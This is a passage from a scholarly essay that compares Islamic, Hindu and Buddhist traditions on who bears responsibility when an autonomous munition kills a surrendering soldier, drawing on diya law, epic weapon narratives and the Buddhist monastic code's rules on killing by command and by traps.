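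A defender of the weapon can answer that the commander formed a general intention at 14:00, of the same kind that the jurists accepted from the mangonel's crew. This is a good answer to Majid, whose own examples show jurists accepting such an intention. It is a weaker answer to an objection based on the duty to grant quarter, because a man in an open field can ask for quarter from whoever is watching, while people behind a wall at night could hardly ask the mangonel's crew for it.

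### The hunter and his dog

The law of hunting is a closer parallel to autonomous weapons than the arrow is. Saputra and Daipon compare AI with trained animals in discussing liability, but none of these writers discusses the hunting rules. Qur'an 5:4 lets Muslims eat what trained hunting animals catch for them, provided that they mention God's name over it. Slaughter for food has religious conditions, and a dog, like a munition, lacks ahliyya (legal capacity), but its kill still counts as lawful slaughter because a person sent it. If the dog runs off and kills without being sent, the meat is forbidden.

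The jurists set detailed conditions for sending an animal to hunt. The hunter must name God as he lets the dog go. The dog must be trained, which they commonly took to mean that it goes when sent, stops when called and does not eat the catch. Many accepted the kill even if the dog took an animal other than the one the hunter had sent it after, though Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, did not. In a well-known report, the Prophet told Adi ibn Hatim not to eat if he found a strange dog beside his own, since he had named God only over his own. The hunter must leave the meat if it is uncertain whose act the kill was.

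The hunting rules are a problem for the capacity argument because they show that the law can attribute to a person a kill by an animal that chooses its own prey. They do not clear the commander, though. His munition went when he sent it and would have stopped when he called it, but it had learned to recognize only one of the signs that should have stopped it from attacking, so it is doubtful that it counts as trained. The parallel is also limited because the hunting rules determine what a Muslim may eat, and hunted animals, unlike soldiers, cannot surrender.

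Majid raises a precedent against his own position. In sura 105 of the Qur'an, flocks of birds destroy Abraha's army by pelting it with stones of baked clay. Someone might argue that this was an attack by self-acting instruments without human intervention, so robots must be allowed too. Majid does not answer this argument. The obvious reply is that God sent the birds, and God's actions do not give a general permission to do the same.

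### Direct killers and indirect causes

If a machine cannot be held liable for a death, a person must be, and Islamic law has detailed rules for deciding who. They first distinguish the direct killer (*mubashir*), whose own act causes the death, from the indirect cause (*mutasabbib*), who creates the conditions for it. Under the Mejelle, an Ottoman civil code of 1869–76, a person who causes harm directly must pay for it even if he did not intend it. A person who causes harm indirectly must pay only if he did something wrong. When one person causes the harm directly and another indirectly, the direct one is liable. For example, a man who digs a pit in a public road without permission must pay if a passer-by falls in, but if someone pushes the passer-by in, the person who pushed must pay instead.

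Liability then depends on what the killer intended. If he deliberately attacked the victim with something that usually kills, the family may demand retaliation. If he killed by mistake, he must free a slave as penance or, if he cannot, fast for two consecutive months. His *'aqila*, the kin group that shares his liabilities, pays the *diya*, the compensation for a death or injury. The classical *diya* for a man's death is a hundred camels.

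Two scholars at al-Azhar University in Egypt applied these rules to robots in the same journal issue of February 2024. Abdul Majeed (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Felony on Oneself and Money*, holds that someone who directs a robot to kill a person with a deadly instrument faces retaliation like any other murderer. If a technical fault makes the robot kill against its controller's intention, she classes the death as a killing by mistake. She treats autonomous robots as inanimate things without capacity. Meshaal (2024), in *Robot Crime and Its Provisions in Islamic Jurisprudence*, does the same, reasoning by analogy with animals and sleeping people.

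In Hanafi law, a rider whose horse tramples someone to death is a direct killer, because the rider's weight helped crush the victim. A man who leads the horse or drives it from behind causes the death only indirectly. He owes no penance, and he owes no compensation if it happened on his own land. Meshaal compares the controller of a robot to the rider, since both steer something with no will of its own.

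That comparison suits a remote-controlled machine better than an autonomous one, which has no rider. Meshaal also quotes a closer rule, from the Hanafi jurist al-Haskafi, about a man who drives an animal and lets it go. As long as the animal keeps up its first run, the law treats him as still driving it, even if he does not follow, and he pays for what it hits. Once it slackens, the driving has ended. The munition had been circling for 26 minutes but was still doing exactly what the commander had set it to do, whereas an animal that slackens has gone back to doing what it likes. This difference weakens any argument by the commander's lawyer that the driving had ended.

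Meshaal also compares a drone that falls out of the sky through a fault to a sleeper who rolls over and crushes someone. The sleeper has no intention and commits no sin because, in the Prophet's phrase, the pen is lifted from him until he wakes. The jurists still make his kin pay and require a penance. They distinguish commands, which bind only people who can understand and obey them, from the causes of a debt, which apply whether or not anyone understood. A child or a madman must also pay for property he destroys.

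This weakens the claim by Muhammad and Rahmani that a machine without capacity leaves nobody responsible. Majid's examples weaken it further. He objects that a robot has no kin to pay diya and cannot fast, but he also cites an archer whose bowstring breaks, sending the arrow back to kill a man in his own ranks. The archer neither intended the death nor controlled the arrow, yet the jurists readily held that his kin should pay, without requiring the weapon itself to have kin.

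Meshaal also asks whether a robot could hold its own money and pay from it. Islamic law already lets some things that are not people hold property or owe debts. A mosque can receive a bequest, and the public treasury can owe a debt. She rejects the idea for robots because human beings run a company or a treasury and answer for how they run it, while a robot would follow its own processing. She also reports the objection that giving robots this status would help makers and owners escape liability.

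### The mangonel that killed its own crew

Several people pulled the ropes of a mangonel together, and sometimes the stone fell back and killed one of them. Al-Nawawi (d. 1277) writes in *Minhaj al-Talibin*, a standard manual of the Shafi'i school, that the dead man's share of the compensation lapses and the kin of the other crew members pay the rest. In a crew of ten, each man, including the one who died, contributed a tenth of the killing, so each share is ten of the hundred camels due. The dead man's share lapses because he cannot owe himself compensation. The kin of each of the nine survivors pay ten camels, so his heirs receive ninety.

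The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama (d. 1223), in *al-Mughni*, records three opinions on a crew of three whose stone goes astray and kills one of them. The first follows the same rule as al-Nawawi, so the heirs receive two thirds of the diya. Under the second, the dead man's own kin pay his third, so the heirs receive the full amount. Under the third, his contribution does not count, and the kin of the two survivors share payment of the whole diya. None of the opinions involves finding out whose pull on the rope sent the stone astray.

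Ibn Qudama holds the people who pull the engine's ropes and release the stone liable, but not the man who put the stone in the sling, just as someone who fits an arrow to another man's bow is not liable for the shot. If the stone kills someone outside the crew, al-Nawawi treats the death as a mistake if the crew did not aim at him, and as intentional if they aimed at him with an engine that usually hits its target. A crew with an accurate engine therefore has less room to plead a mistake, and the same should hold for the users of an accurate munition.

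### The commander, the operator and the programmer

In the test case the commander released the munition himself. If the munition resembles a mangonel, he is the direct killer and is liable even though he did not want a surrendering man dead. He is an indirect cause if it resembles a driven animal, and is then liable only if he was at fault, which is easy to show from what he had read in the manual. The choice of analogy matters more for his penance than for the compensation.

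Suppose a separate operator had launched it on the commander's order. The Mejelle attributes an act to the person who does it, not the person who ordered it, unless the order amounted to compulsion. Without compulsion, the operator would be the direct killer, however junior. If the launch had needed two people, each turning a key, the mangonel rule would divide the diya equally between their kin.

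Unlike the man who put the stone in the sling, who had no say in where it fell, the programmer wrote the description the munition used to select its victim. He is more like the digger of the pit, so he pays only if he was at fault and no direct killer is liable in his place. Saputra and Daipon would call it negligence if a developer knew that a system could misclassify people and left out safeguards. Here the maker disclosed what it had not tested and the commander went ahead anyway, so the commander bears most of the fault. The maker would be hard to excuse if it had claimed in the manual that the munition recognized every common sign of surrender.

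The killing was probably a mistake in law, even though the munition hit the man it dived at, unlike the arrow from the broken bow, which went astray. Al-Sarakhsi discusses a Muslim who takes a man in the enemy's ranks for an unbeliever, shoots him and finds that he has killed a fellow Muslim. He says this is, strictly speaking, deliberate, because the archer hit the person he aimed at. The law still counts it as a mistake because the Prophet required diya when Muslims killed al-Yaman, a Muslim, in the same way. A munition has no beliefs, so the error must lie in the commander's belief that anyone carrying a long weapon across that farmland was still fighting.

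Saputra and Daipon suggest a harsher category, quasi-intentional killing, for anyone who uses AI where harm is likely. Classical jurists mostly kept that category for a deliberate blow with something that does not usually kill, such as a light stick. A warhead usually does kill, and extending the category to recklessness would be a modern development.

The best precedent for who should pay is an expedition under Khalid ibn al-Walid, which Meshaal cites for a different purpose. Khalid called on the Banu Jadhima, an Arab tribe, to accept Islam. They did not know how to say "we have submitted" and used a cruder word for changing religion. Khalid had some of them killed and took others prisoner, then ordered each of his men to kill his own captive. Ibn Umar, one of the men, refused and told his companions to refuse. When the Prophet heard, he raised his hands and declared before God that he had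 no part in what Khalid had done. According to a further report, the Prophet sent Ali with money to pay diya for all the dead. The jurists inferred that the public treasury pays when a ruler or his deputy kills through an error of judgement.

Much like the Banu Jadhima, the soldier with his rifle flat above his head surrendered sincerely, in a form the other side was not equipped to recognize. On this precedent, the state that sent the commander owes the full diya, not the commander's family or the programmer's.

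In a second precedent, the Prophet ordered only half the diya. During a raid on the tribe of Khath'am, some people bowed in prayer to show they were Muslims, and the raiders killed them without checking. Al-Khattabi, an early commentator, explained that the victims had contributed to their own deaths by living among the enemy. Al-Baghawi thought the payment was meant to console the families, or to warn Muslims who fail to check in a doubtful case. Al-Khattabi's reasoning would be harsh on the soldier in the test case, who could not have known which gesture the software recognized. The warning al-Baghawi described applies fairly well to the commander.

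In both precedents the victims had professed Islam. If the soldier was not a Muslim, his family's claim depends on Qur'an 4:92, which also requires diya for a victim whose people have a treaty with the Muslims. A jurist could say that the soldier's request for quarter already protected him, or that the Geneva Conventions are such a treaty. A stricter jurist could answer that quarter begins only when somebody grants it. Nobody who could have granted it was watching at 14:26, so on that view his family would receive nothing.

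## Hindu texts on fair combat and weapons that cannot be recalled

The Hindu epics describe weapons that keep acting after their users release them. These are closer precedents for autonomous weapons than the runaway horse or hunting dog that a Muslim jurist would have to rely on. The heroes charge arrows, or even blades of grass, with sacred formulas, and the weapon then multiplies in the air, finds the enemy and in some cases comes back when its owner calls it. These weapons never existed, but the poets set terms for their use, and the characters argue about who may have one, whom it may strike and what its owner should do if he cannot stop it.

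The same texts contain rules for ordinary fighting, and Hindu tradition is divided on them. *Dharmayuddha* is war fought by the rules of righteousness, or *dharma*, and *kutayuddha* is war fought by deceit. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Zuzana Špicová, a Sanskrit scholar in Prague, associates dharmayuddha with the Laws of Manu and with Bhishma, the elderly general of the Mahabharata. She associates kutayuddha with the Arthashastra and, in the epic, with Krishna, a god in human form who drives the hero Arjuna's chariot.

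### The rules of righteous war

Verse 7.90 of the *Manusmriti* forbids a warrior to strike with concealed weapons or with arrows that are barbed, poisoned or on fire (Jha 1920, *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi*). In his medieval commentary, Medhatithi explains that a concealed weapon has a blade inside a wooden exterior, and that pulling out a barbed arrow tears flesh the arrow had not touched. He adds that these rules concern "superphysical results", so they seem to affect what happens to the warrior after death more than his chances of winning.

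This is a plain ban on particular weapons, a kind of rule that Mohammad Taha Ali said he did not find in classical Islamic law. But it hardly restricts loitering munitions. They are not disguised as something else, and a commentator who counted their warheads as flaming shafts would have to ban artillery as well.

The next three verses (7.91–93) list people a warrior must not strike. Some have surrendered by joining their palms, sitting down or saying "I am yours". Others are asleep, naked, badly wounded, afraid, without armour or holding a broken weapon. The list also covers anyone who is running away, only watching or fighting somebody else.

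In the Mahabharata, the Pandavas and their cousins the Kauravas agree on similar terms before an eighteen-day battle over a kingdom. In Ganguli's *Mahabharata Bhishma Parva*, part of a Victorian translation of the whole epic, chariot fighters may fight only chariot fighters, and foot soldiers only foot soldiers. Warriors must give notice before striking and spare an opponent who is unprepared, panic-stricken, retreating, seeking quarter or busy with someone else. They must never strike drivers, drummers or men who carry weapons to the fighters.

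These rules protect more people than IHL does. IHL lets a soldier shoot an enemy who is running away or has not noticed him. As Balkaran and Dorn (2022) point out, it also permits ambushes and surprise attacks, which the epics reject. Taken literally, the epic rules would forbid most of what modern armies do, with or without autonomous weapons. Snipers fire without warning, and artillery crews also fire on infantry. The objection that an autonomous weapon is not a matched opponent therefore applies to nearly every weapon since the musket. The rule on quarter is more useful because a modern army could follow it.

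### Crooked war, and heroes who practise it

Kautilya, to whom the Arthashastra is attributed, shows no interest in evenly matched combat. His manual includes recipes for poisonous smoke, a list of fixed and movable war machines, and a device for dropping a wall or a stone on an enemy king at worship. In his chapter on sieges he suggests catching birds that nest in the enemy's fort, tying incendiary powder to their tails and letting them fly home. These birds are among the closest ancient equivalents of a loitering munition, since the attacker chose the fort but not which roof the bird would land on.

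Yet in the same chapter Kautilya warns against using fire on a fort that could be taken another way. He says fire cannot be trusted because it destroys people, grain, cattle and gold, leaving the conqueror only a ruin. He also tells troops who storm a fort or camp to spare anyone who has fallen, turned back, surrendered, thrown away his weapons or stopped fighting. Much of this list also appears in Manu. Kautilya's reasons seem practical, because a king who means to rule the survivors wants them alive and willing to surrender.

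The same figure can also speak for both schools. In Ganguli's *Mahabharata Santi Parva*, Yudhishthira, the eldest Pandava, asks Bhishma how a king can win by "offending slightly against the rules of righteousness". Bhishma, the model of fair fighting, agrees to tell him, arguing that someone has to restrain robbers.

In the battle, both sides break nearly everything they agreed to. In Špicová's account, six Kaurava chariot fighters surround Arjuna's sixteen-year-old son on the thirteenth day, strip him of chariot and armour, and bring about his death. A day later Arjuna shoots off the hand of a man who is about to win a duel against someone else. The Pandavas then trick the general Drona into laying down his weapons and kill him. When the warrior Karna's chariot wheel sticks in the mud, he recites the rules that protect the disadvantaged, and Krishna asks where his dharma was before. Each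 side excuses its latest breach by pointing to the other's last one, until Drona's son Ashwatthama attacks the Pandava camp at night and kills nearly everyone asleep in it. In Špicová's reading, unfair fighting in the epic brings victory but even more death than fair fighting, which brings only defeat and death.

This makes the epic awkward to use as law, because a hero's doing something doesn't prove that he was allowed to. The other characters' reactions and the hero's later fate are better evidence, although a poem is still limited evidence of law.

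### What the Puranas add

The Puranas are large collections of myth and teaching from roughly 300 to 1000 CE, and most Hindus know their stories far better than the older Vedic hymns. In *Exploring Hindu ethics of warfare*, Balkaran and Dorn (2024) found much the same rules of combat in the Puranas as in the epics. In the Agni Purana, a righteous king's men do not kill people who are retreating, watching, unarmed or fallen, and they carry the wounded off the field. The Bhagavata Purana also protects an enemy who is distracted, mad or drunk, a protection that has no counterpart in IHL.

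The Puranas mainly add penalties for breaking the rules. According to a passage in the Padma Purana, a man who strikes an opponent who is wounded, dispirited or fighting someone else goes to a hell named Raurava, and afterwards becomes the slave of the man he struck. Gods are also liable, and Vishnu has to be born among human beings seven times for killing a woman who was protecting demons.

The rules are not uniform even here. The Agni Purana also advises fighting openly when strong and treacherously when weak, and at one point attacking people in their sleep, though Balkaran and Dorn find such advice in hardly any other Purana. According to the Vamana Purana, it is no sin to kill one person for the sake of many, a principle that would allow killing a human shield without any of the conditions al-Ghazali sets.

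Balkaran and Dorn's work grew out of an ICRC initiative to find convergences between Hindu texts and IHL, and they sometimes see convergence a little too readily. For example, they compare the ban on killing Brahmins, the priestly caste, with IHL's protection of religious personnel. But IHL protects chaplains because of their job, whereas the ban protects Brahmins by birth, which would include Drona, a Brahmin who led an army.

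### Two warriors with the same weapon

After the night massacre, the Pandavas track Ashwatthama to a riverbank. In Ganguli's translation, he picks up a blade of grass, uses sacred formulas to turn it into a weapon called the brahmashira, and releases it with the words "For the destruction of the Pandavas". Arjuna, who learned the same weapon from the same teacher, Drona, releases his own to neutralize it. Two sages step between the blazing weapons and rebuke this as rash, saying that earlier warriors also knew such weapons but never used them on human beings.

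Arjuna calls his weapon back. Only a person who has led a chaste and disciplined life can do this, and the weapon beheads anyone else who tries. Ashwatthama admits that he cannot recall his, so he redirects it into the wombs of the Pandava women, where it kills Arjuna's unborn grandson. Krishna revives the child and condemns Ashwatthama to wander the earth alone for 3,000 years.

The episode supports holding the user responsible for a weapon he cannot stop. Ashwatthama pleads that he feared for his life and cannot recall the weapon, but this does not excuse him. If anything, releasing a weapon he had never learned to recall is part of his offence.

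The story gives less support to the idea that a weapon is acceptable if its user can recall it. The sages rebuke both men, including the one who can recall his weapon. Drona had ordered his son never to use the weapon, even in the greatest danger, and especially not against human beings. According to an entry in the Cologne Digital Sanskrit Dictionaries, he let Arjuna use it only against an attacker who was more than human. Drona's restriction concerned the target, much like the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

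Recall also works differently in the poem, where the two weapons are identical and a man's character determines whether he can recall his. The commander in the test case could have recalled his munition whatever his character, but nothing prompted him to, while Arjuna was prompted by two sages standing in front of him.

### A weapon that stops for the unarmed

The Narayana weapon, which appears earlier in the battle, looks like a better precedent. In Ganguli's translation, the god Narayana gives it to Drona on the condition that he never use it in haste, because it does not return without destroying the foe. Drona must also never hurl it at people who have abandoned their chariots or weapons, asked for quarter or surrendered. Anyone who uses it against people he should not kill will suffer badly from it himself.

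Ashwatthama inherits the weapon and uses it to avenge his father, who had laid down his arms because of a half-truth. Yudhishthira had told him that Ashwatthama was dead, adding the word "elephant". In Ganguli's *Mahabharata Drona Parva*, a speaker on Yudhishthira's own side calls this "an untruth in the garb of truth".

In Ganguli's translation, the weapon fills the sky with burning arrows, iron balls and razor-edged discs. Krishna forbids the Pandava soldiers to run and tells them to put down their weapons and step onto the ground. He explains that the weapon will kill anyone who resists, even in thought, but not those who stand unarmed on the ground. Everyone obeys except Arjuna's brother Bhima, who attacks, and the weapon's whole force falls on his head. In the next chapter, Arjuna and Krishna drag Bhima from his chariot and disarm him, and the weapon subsides.

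Whitaker (2002), in *How the Gods Kill*, gives good reasons not to read this as an ancient model of an autonomous weapon that recognizes surrender. He argues that the weapon does not follow the warriors' code at all. If it did, it would have spared the protected people without its owner's help, and Narayana's warning would have been pointless. Limiting the targets was the owner's duty. Whitaker also notices that Krishna stops the soldiers from fleeing. The code protects a fleeing man, so if flight would not have saved them, the weapon was working on some other principle.

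Whitaker thinks that principle is *tejas*, the fiery energy from which the poets make their divine weapons. In his reading, chariots, arms and anger all contain tejas, and the weapon feeds on it. Soldiers deprive the weapon of tejas when they disarm, calm down and stand on the earth, which absorbs the energy. Whitaker concedes that the poem does not state outright that the weapon grows by consuming its victims' tejas. He infers this, though he finds the same process in other episodes. His point about Narayana's warning doesn't depend on this inference.

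Whitaker sees the weapon as more like a munition with a target profile than a merciful opponent. It reacts to certain features, and a man who lacks them survives. The Pandava soldiers knew which features mattered because Krishna, who understood the weapon, shouted instructions to them, but the soldier in the test case had no such adviser.

As soon as the Narayana weapon subsides, the soldiers it spared pick up their arms and form ranks again. Duryodhana, the Kaurava king, asks Ashwatthama to repeat the attack, but he answers that nobody can use the weapon twice. A defender of harder-to-fool weapons might cite this episode, since soldiers could use the same trick against a machine that spares everyone who puts down a rifle. But soldiers have always faced this problem with human opponents, and the usual remedy is to take them prisoner, which neither the Narayana weapon nor the munition could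 do.

### "Merely an instrument"

Cherniak's *Maha·bhárata Book Six Bhishma Volume One* (2021) presents the Bhagavad Gita, a conversation between Krishna and Arjuna, in its setting within the Mahabharata. The armies have drawn up, and Arjuna does not want to fight because he sees relatives and teachers on the other side. Krishna persuades him over eighteen chapters. In the eleventh, Krishna shows himself as all-destroying time and says he has already slain these men, so Arjuna should be "merely an instrument" (11.33). The Sanskrit word translated as "instrument", *nimitta*, can also mean an occasion or a secondary cause.

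The argument that a machine might kill righteously as the instrument of a commander's will, as Arjuna does for Krishna, requires the commander to take God's place. Krishna knows exactly who will die, and in the next verse he names four of them. The commander at 14:00 knew only that if his munition killed anyone, it would be a person on foot with a long weapon. He did not know enough to relieve anyone else of the need to look.

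Arjuna also decides for himself. Near the end, Krishna tells him to think over everything he has heard and then do as he wishes (18.63). But a few verses earlier Krishna warns him that his own nature will make him fight even if he refuses (18.59–60), so the Gita's position on free choice is complicated. Readers have always disagreed about how literally to take the fighting. Balkaran and Dorn contrast Gandhi, who read the battle figuratively and defended non-violence, with the nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak, who read it literally and accepted violence in some situations. The verse on being an instrument can show that a killer may act without hatred or personal ambition, but it is poor evidence about who should pick the target.

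### Can a machine take over a warrior's duty?

Krishna's main argument is that Arjuna must do his *svadharma*, his particular duty. Arjuna is a *kshatriya*, a member of the warrior caste, and in the epics only that caste has the right to fight. Balkaran and Dorn suggest that a modern reader could take this caste to mean the uniformed personnel of a state. A machine has no svadharma, because it belongs to no caste, wears no uniform, earns no place in heaven, and is not reborn to face the consequences of its actions.

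An autonomous weapon's lack of svadharma settles little by itself, because a bow has none either. The Islamic argument from legal capacity has the same problem. War elephants are a more awkward example, because an elephant tramples people its rider never picked out, yet the rules treat it as an ordinary way to fight, provided that the rider meets another elephant rider. Unlike an autonomous weapon, though, the elephant has a man on its neck throughout the fight.

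A stronger argument draws on Krishna's well-known statement in the Gita that it is better to do one's own duty badly than another's well (3.35). Kahn thought an officer might be obliged to send machines if they were better than his soldiers at sparing civilians. A kshatriya could reply that the duty remains his even if a machine would make fewer mistakes, so he must still face his opponent and spare him if he asks. Someone in Kahn's position would object that this puts the warrior's soul ahead of the lives of the people he shoots by mistake. The objection is fair, and Krishna's statement does not resolve it, because he is comparing two roles a person might take up and does not consider what a warrior may delegate within his own.

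Svadharma therefore imposes no general ban, but it leaves the commander with the whole duty after he releases the munition. He can defend his position through a machine, because that requires only stopping the enemy, but sparing a man who seeks quarter requires someone to notice him.

### Project Udbhav and the AI Brahmastra

In 2023 the Indian Army and the United Service Institution of India, a military think tank in Delhi, began Project Udbhav. The project studies ancient works on statecraft and war, including the Arthashastra and the Mahabharata, to find lessons for a modern army. In May 2024 General Manoj Pande, then the army chief, reported that it had found substantial common ground between Indian and Western thinkers. Earlier, in 1996, Christopher Weeramantry cited the epics against nuclear weapons as a judge of the International Court of Justice.

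The Sanskrit scholar Greg Bailey, whom Balkaran and Dorn quote at length, gives reasons for caution about all such projects. He describes strongly nationalistic writing from before and just after independence that compared ancient Indian tactics with modern Western ones. He also warns that there is no real knowledge of how anyone applied these ethics, and questions what they can contribute to wars with armoured vehicles, rockets and aircraft, in which the fighters never meet eye to eye. A further difficulty with Project Udbhav is that its sources include both the leading text on righteous war and the leading text on crooked war, so an officer can find support in the tradition for either approach.

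*Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra* comes from IDSA, a defence institute in Delhi, but its author speaks only for himself. He compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outdo people at most mental work, with the Brahmastra, a supreme weapon in the epics. Popular retellings merge it with Ashwatthama's brahmashira. He argues that Drona gave the weapon to the wrong person and that the world may be about to do the same with AGI. He says nobody should create AGI unless someone takes responsibility for the consequences, and he wants India to lead an international task force modelled on the body that sets rules against money laundering.

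The comparison is useful for considering who should have a dangerous technology, though even there the epic is discouraging, because Drona knew his son Ashwatthama was unreliable and still gave in to his begging. The comparison works badly for loss of control. The IDSA piece warns of a machine that forms its own aims, whereas Ashwatthama's weapon did what he told it to, and the problem was what he wanted. The piece also describes Arjuna as firing in retaliation. In Ganguli's text, Arjuna fires only to neutralize the other weapon and wishes his enemy well as he does so. Vyasa, one of the two sages, says explicitly that Arjuna did not act in anger. This difference matters for drawing policy from the story because it makes Arjuna's shot more like missile defence than a counter-strike.

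### The man with the rifle above his head

The two schools agree that the dead soldier should have been spared. In the Mahabharata, a warrior must not strike a man who seeks quarter. Manu's list of surrender gestures does not include holding up a rifle, but it is broad enough to cover a frightened man who has stopped fighting. Kautilya would also have granted him safety.

They disagree about the release of the munition. A strict follower of dharmayuddha would condemn it even if no one had surrendered, because the commander gave no notice and sent an aircraft against men on foot. Since that standard would also condemn an ordinary mortar, a modern reader would probably fall back on Narayana's terms, which forbid acting in haste or turning the weapon on people who have given up. The commander could say that he aimed it at thirty advancing men and that one of them gave up later. But he had a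 duty to keep the weapon off protected people, and he released it without arranging for anyone to watch for the gestures of surrender he knew it might miss. On these terms the release was wrong, though much less wrong than Ashwatthama's, because the commander meant no harm to anyone who had stopped fighting.

A follower of Kautilya would allow the release but might call it bad policy, because enemy soldiers who hear that the munition kills men who surrender will have less reason to surrender.

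Neither school says much about who is responsible for the death. These passages contain no rules on compensation like the Islamic ones, and the penalties they describe come after the wrongdoer's own death. The Padma Purana condemns the man who strikes, which leaves open whether a commander counts as having struck. One of its stories suggests that he might. A Brahmin whose son has been killed goes to the court of King Rama and tells him that the sin will fall on him, because his carelessness let the killing happen. This is close to the modern idea that a commander is responsible for what he should have prevented. It is also an ugly precedent, because Rama meets his responsibility by finding and killing a low-caste ascetic, whose real offence in the best-known version was to practise austerities forbidden to his caste.

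The verdict would be harder to defend if the enemy had shot surrendering men the week before. The commander could then argue, as Krishna did to Karna, that the other side had lost its right to complain. Characters in the Mahabharata repeatedly accept that argument, and by the last night of the war it leads Ashwatthama to attack the sleeping army in its tents.

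## Buddhist analysis of killing by command or by device

Buddhist writers on killing start with the mind of the person who acts. The Buddha taught that the moral weight of an act, or *kamma* (*karma* in Sanskrit), comes from the intention behind it, *cetana*, and later brings good or bad results to the person who acted. An accident and a murder may look the same from outside but differ in kamma. A munition has no intentions, so a Buddhist judging the death of the surrendering soldier has to find a human intention that caused it.

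The most detailed Buddhist discussion of killing by command or by device is in the Vinaya, the monastic code. It does not bind lay commanders, but the monks who compiled it had to decide, case by case, when a death counts as someone's act, and their decisions are the closest thing Buddhism has to a criminal law of killing.

### Five conditions

The Pali commentaries, many traditionally attributed to the fifth-century monk Buddhaghosa, set five conditions for an act of killing. There must be a living being, the killer must know that it is a living being, he must intend to kill it, he must make an effort to do so, and the being must die from that effort. A hunter who shoots a log believing it is a deer has not killed anything, though his intention was bad. A driver who runs over a child asleep under a pile of leaves lacks the knowledge and the intention.

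The commander in the test case seems to meet all five conditions. He knew that about thirty living men were crossing the farmland, he wanted to kill one of them, he released the munition, and a man died. It is unclear whether his knowledge and intention had to concern this man in particular. The munition meets neither the knowledge condition nor the intention condition, so in Buddhist terms it did not commit a killing.

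None of the five conditions mentions surrender, innocence or a just cause, so killing an enemy who is firing back also meets them. The commentaries grade killings by the victim's virtue, the effort involved and the strength of the killer's passions, so a surrender might make the act worse. But a Buddhist would have a question about the release at 14:00 even if every soldier in the block had fought to the end, a case that would trouble a Muslim jurist much less.

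### Orders and traps in the monastic code

A monk who intentionally kills a human being loses his place in the community for good. The translation in Dhamma.gift's *Vinaya Piṭaka* counts killing with the body, with something attached to the body, or with "something released" as killing by one's own hand, so an arrow in flight is still the archer's act. The commentary lists other ways to kill, including commands and fixed devices such as traps.

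A monk who tells another monk "Kill so-and-so" commits a minor offence as soon as he gives the order. If the named person dies, both monks are guilty of the full offence, even if the killer mistook the victim for someone else. If another person dies, only the killer is guilty, even if he thought he had the right man. Likewise, only the killer is guilty if he was told to kill before the meal and does it afterwards. The commentary applies the same rule to instructions about the place, the weapon, the way of using it and the victim's posture. For example, a monk who orders his student to kill a man while the man is sitting in meditation does not commit the full offence if the student kills him while he is asleep in bed.

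An instigator who regrets his command remains liable unless he tells the agent not to kill. If he does and the agent kills anyway, only the agent is guilty. Under the parallel rule on theft, an instigator whose message does not arrive in time remains liable.

The rules on pits differ from those on commands because a pit, unlike a person, cannot disobey. A monk who digs one for a particular person commits the full offence if that person falls in and dies. If he digs one without choosing a victim, thinking "Whatever falls into it, will die", he is still responsible for the killing, but the gravity of his offence depends on what dies. If a human being dies, he is a murderer and must leave the community. If a spirit dies, he commits a lesser but still serious offence, and if an ordinary animal dies, he need only confess.

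The commentary applies this rule to every attempt to kill that has no particular victim, and it makes withdrawal difficult. A monk who changes his mind must fill in the pit so thoroughly that nobody could even stumble there. If he built a trap, he must break it up so that nobody can put it back together.

A monk commits no offence if he does not act intentionally, does not know what he is doing or is not aiming at death. In one case, a monk sat down on a bench and crushed a boy lying under an old cloth. The Buddha found him not guilty of the death, but ruled that sitting on a seat without checking it would be a minor offence from then on. In another case, a monk gave a companion poison to see what it would do, and the companion died. This was a serious offence, but did not lead to expulsion.

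### The pit or the misdirected order

In the test case, the rule on pits and the rule on misdirected orders lead to opposite verdicts. If the munition is like a pit, the commander is guilty of killing the man, because he set a device for whoever might come along. If it is like an agent under orders, the commander is not guilty, because he ordered it to kill fighters and it killed a man who had stopped fighting. The agent would be guilty instead, but because it is a machine, nobody is guilty.

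The pit is the better analogy. The rule on misdirected orders depends on a named victim, and the commander named nobody. The munition's instructions described a person on foot with a long weapon, inside a certain area, during a certain 40 minutes. The munition killed such a person there at 14:26 and departed from none of the details that the commentary lists. The commander may say that he meant only men who were still fighting, but he knew that the instructions captured this very imperfectly.

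When an agent kills the wrong man, the code clears the instigator because the agent himself looked at the person in front of him and decided to kill. That intention makes the agent responsible for the death. A munition has no intention that could take the place of the commander's.

In some of the code's cases, the killer is much closer to a mindless agent. In one, a monk sends another monk into a wilderness where predatory animals live, and they kill him. The sender is guilty of murder if he intended the death, and otherwise has committed no offence. The animals' decision to attack does not excuse a sender who counted on it. The ruling is the same for a wilderness full of criminals, who certainly have intentions. So another mind in the chain clears the instigator only if it does something other than what he intended.

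Unlike a pit, the munition moved in search of a target, which makes it more like a missile, but the result is the same. According to the commentary, a man who shoots with the thought "let anyone die" is responsible for whichever death follows. Under the same commentary, if a monk sets out to kill a group, the death of any one member completes the offence, and the thirty infantry were such a group.

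A defender of the commander could answer that the soldier left that group when he raised his rifle above his head. In a relevant case from the commentary, a monk sees a goat lying down and decides to come back and kill it after dark. The goat wanders off, a man lies down in its place, and the monk kills him, still thinking he is a goat. The monk is guilty of murder because he meant to kill the living being in front of him and did. The commander likewise meant to kill whoever matched the profile when the munition dived. The comparison is a little unfair to the commander, since the monk was standing over his victim and could have looked more closely. But absence does not excuse the man who digs a pit, who is also somewhere else when his victim falls in.

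If the commander had changed his mind at 14:25 and sent the recall signal, but jamming had blocked it, he would still be liable. The command analogy supports this because his message did not arrive, and the pit analogy does too because the pit was still open. The munition lands and disarms itself after 40 minutes, like a pit that fills itself in, and this is a point in favour of its design.

If the commander sends the munition to find one particular officer by his face and it kills the officer's brother, the rule on misdirected orders leaves nobody guilty, because the order specified one victim and a different person died. Treating the munition as a missile instead may not close this gap. The commentary holds an archer guilty if he shoots one man after mistaking him for another, but not if he aims at one man and hits another through bad aim. A recognition error resembles both cases. A more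 precise instruction can therefore make it easier for the person who gave it to escape blame, which is the opposite of what most designers of these weapons would expect.

That outcome is consistent with the Vinaya, where many cases end with somebody dead and nobody expelled, and where the tradition favours the accused if there is doubt. The code exists to determine who may remain a monk. It has no equivalent of diya and does not require someone to pay for every death, so an acquittal under it is weaker evidence of innocence than it looks. The case of the boy on the bench also counts against the commander. Even if he did not murder the soldier, he had read in the manual about the untested gestures and left nobody to check.

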